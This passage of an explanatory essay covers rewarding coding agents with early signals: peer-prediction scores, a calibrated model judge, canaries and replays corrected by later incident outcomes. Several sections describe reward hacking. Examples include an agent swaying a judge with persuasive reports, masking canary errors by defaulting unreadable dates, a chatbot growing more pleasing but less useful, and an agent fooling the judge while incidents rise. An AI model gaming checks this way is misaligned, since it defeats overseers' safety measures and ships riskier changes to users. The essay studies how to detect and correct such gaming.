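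r · ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

where q is their forecast, q′ the one before it and r the final one. An agent that lowers the forecast of no incident from 98% to 90% earns 0.25 if the market closes at 80%, and loses 0.07 if it closes at 99%.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with someone normally tempts them to mislead that person, or to hedge towards what everyone already believed. Here, enough later forecasters bring new information to outweigh any one person's influence, so each does best to report honestly if the others do. The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and each have some information about the outcome, and that their information is independent given the outcome.

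Copies of one model fit the assumption of common starting beliefs unusually well, but they are likely to violate the assumption of independence. They learned from the same data, so if one copy forgets that customer records can be 15 years old, the others probably will too. When errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand provide hardly any more. In Kaddour's experiment, the fresh copies that reviewed patches were overconfident on average for all three models, so even mixing models from different companies might not solve the problem of shared errors.

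A company can make the copies' information more independent by giving them different evidence. One could examine the customer records, another the incident history, and a third the programs that call the function. The copies would still share the same gaps in reasoning. The published tests of these ideas mostly involve people. For example, *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such scores on 14 sets of human forecasts to pick out the better forecasters before any outcome was known. Averaging only their forecasts beat averaging everyone's. That test would be worth repeating with copies of a model on claims that have already resolved.

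### A judge that knows how sure it is

A company can also ask a model whether the work is right and use the answer as the reward. But an overconfident judge rewards bad work almost as much as good work. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried to solve this by calibrating the judge. Their judge, with about 27 billion parameters, reads a maths problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They average its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", because order affects the result, and then adjust the probabilities with a curve fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions written by other models.

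They used this reward to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared it with other rewards under the same settings.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training on the judge's scores improved the model about as much as training on the answer key, which the judge did not have access to. There was also no sign that the model learned to exploit the judge over the 100 training steps, since the average reward stayed slightly below the model's true accuracy. These results come from one training run per reward, and the judge was much larger than the model being trained.

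The judge did worse on hard problems. When training used only problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The trained model reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. On code, only 74% of the solutions that the judge rated above 90% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it, so it can't detect the unusual input that breaks a hidden test. A claim that code is "safe to merge" depends on how the code handles such inputs.

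About 100 labelled examples of code reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Such examples are easy to collect when 40% of them are failures, as they were in this test. At 2 incidents per 1,000 changes, collecting 100 failures would take about 50,000 changes.

### Do early rewards teach an agent to look safe?

Supporters of early rewards can point out that training on late outcomes alone is barely practical. A judge or a replay can score all eight of an agent's attempts at a task within minutes and distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. At most one of the eight will ever be merged and have an outcome. Critics answer that an agent trained on an early signal learns to produce that signal. In the shop experiment, the chatbot became both more pleasing and less useful. Cursor's Composer, which learns from users' reactions within hours, found ways to avoid bad rewards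 without doing better work.

Both are right about their own cases, which differ in what the evaluator could see. The maths judge could see the whole solution, and the answer was already right or wrong. The shop's customers couldn't check the products' features and had to trust the chatbot. Liang's remedy was itself an early reward, from a simulation rather than a real purchase, and it worked because the chatbot could no longer raise its reward by talking.

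For each early signal, a company can ask how an agent could improve it without making the change safer. A persuasive report can sway a judge that reads it. Reports don't affect a canary, but an agent can keep the canary's error count down by replacing every unreadable date with a default value. A replay that compares the old and new totals would catch this, and would miss only failures on inputs that weren't recorded. This suggests that replays and canaries should count for more in training than judges' opinions, and that no judge should see the agent's own claim. This reasoning is based only on how the signals work, though. I know of no experiment that ranks them by how quickly a coding agent learns to exploit them.

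### Correcting early scores with real outcomes

The two kinds of evidence can be combined. A company could proceed as follows:

1. Before the merge, it replays recorded traffic through the change and asks a judge for a probability. It trains the agent on the resulting score.
2. It adds the canary's result a few hours later.
3. When the 30 days are over, the incident reviewer decides what really happened.
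4. The company compares these verdicts with the early scores, works out how often each signal was wrong, and recalibrates the judge.
5. It trains the current agent with the corrected signals.

In this setup, the company uses late outcomes mainly to correct the judge. It could also give the agent a second reward equal to the real outcome minus the early score, so that the two rewards add up to the real outcome. But by then the agent has changed, and the second reward would be for an older version's work. A recalibrated judge can score what the current version writes. Training the judge's first estimate towards its estimate after the canary, as in temporal-difference learning, would make recalibration faster.

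If the company can't investigate every change, it can investigate a random tenth. For each of these, it adds ten times the difference between the real score and the early score to the early score, which keeps the average right even if the early scores are biased. Random checks may be enough on their own. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when a claim might not be checked, because the chance of a check only multiplies the expected score by a constant.

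The closest real example is a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, described in *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020). The project aimed to forecast whether findings from 3,000 social science publications would hold up if someone repeated the study. Other teams could repeat only about 250, so the project combined markets that pay out on the real results with surrogate scoring of forecasts that nobody would check. The paper does not report how well the surrogate scores matched the later results.

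Some evidence supports individual steps. OpenAI found a fault in its simulation by comparing simulated rates with real ones, and it says it has since fixed the fault. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a reward that used the answer key for correctness and the judge for partial credit on failed attempts. The model reached 75.7% on the hard problems with this reward and 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference too small to mean much. No one appears to have published a test of the full cycle on an agent's claims about code.

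Its main weakness is probably the delay in noticing that an early signal has become unreliable. Suppose an agent learns to fool the judge and its incident rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. The company would need about 5,000 changes made after the increase to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and would have to wait 30 days after the last of them. At 1,000 changes a week, that takes more than nine weeks, during which the agent keeps training on a reward that no longer measures safety.
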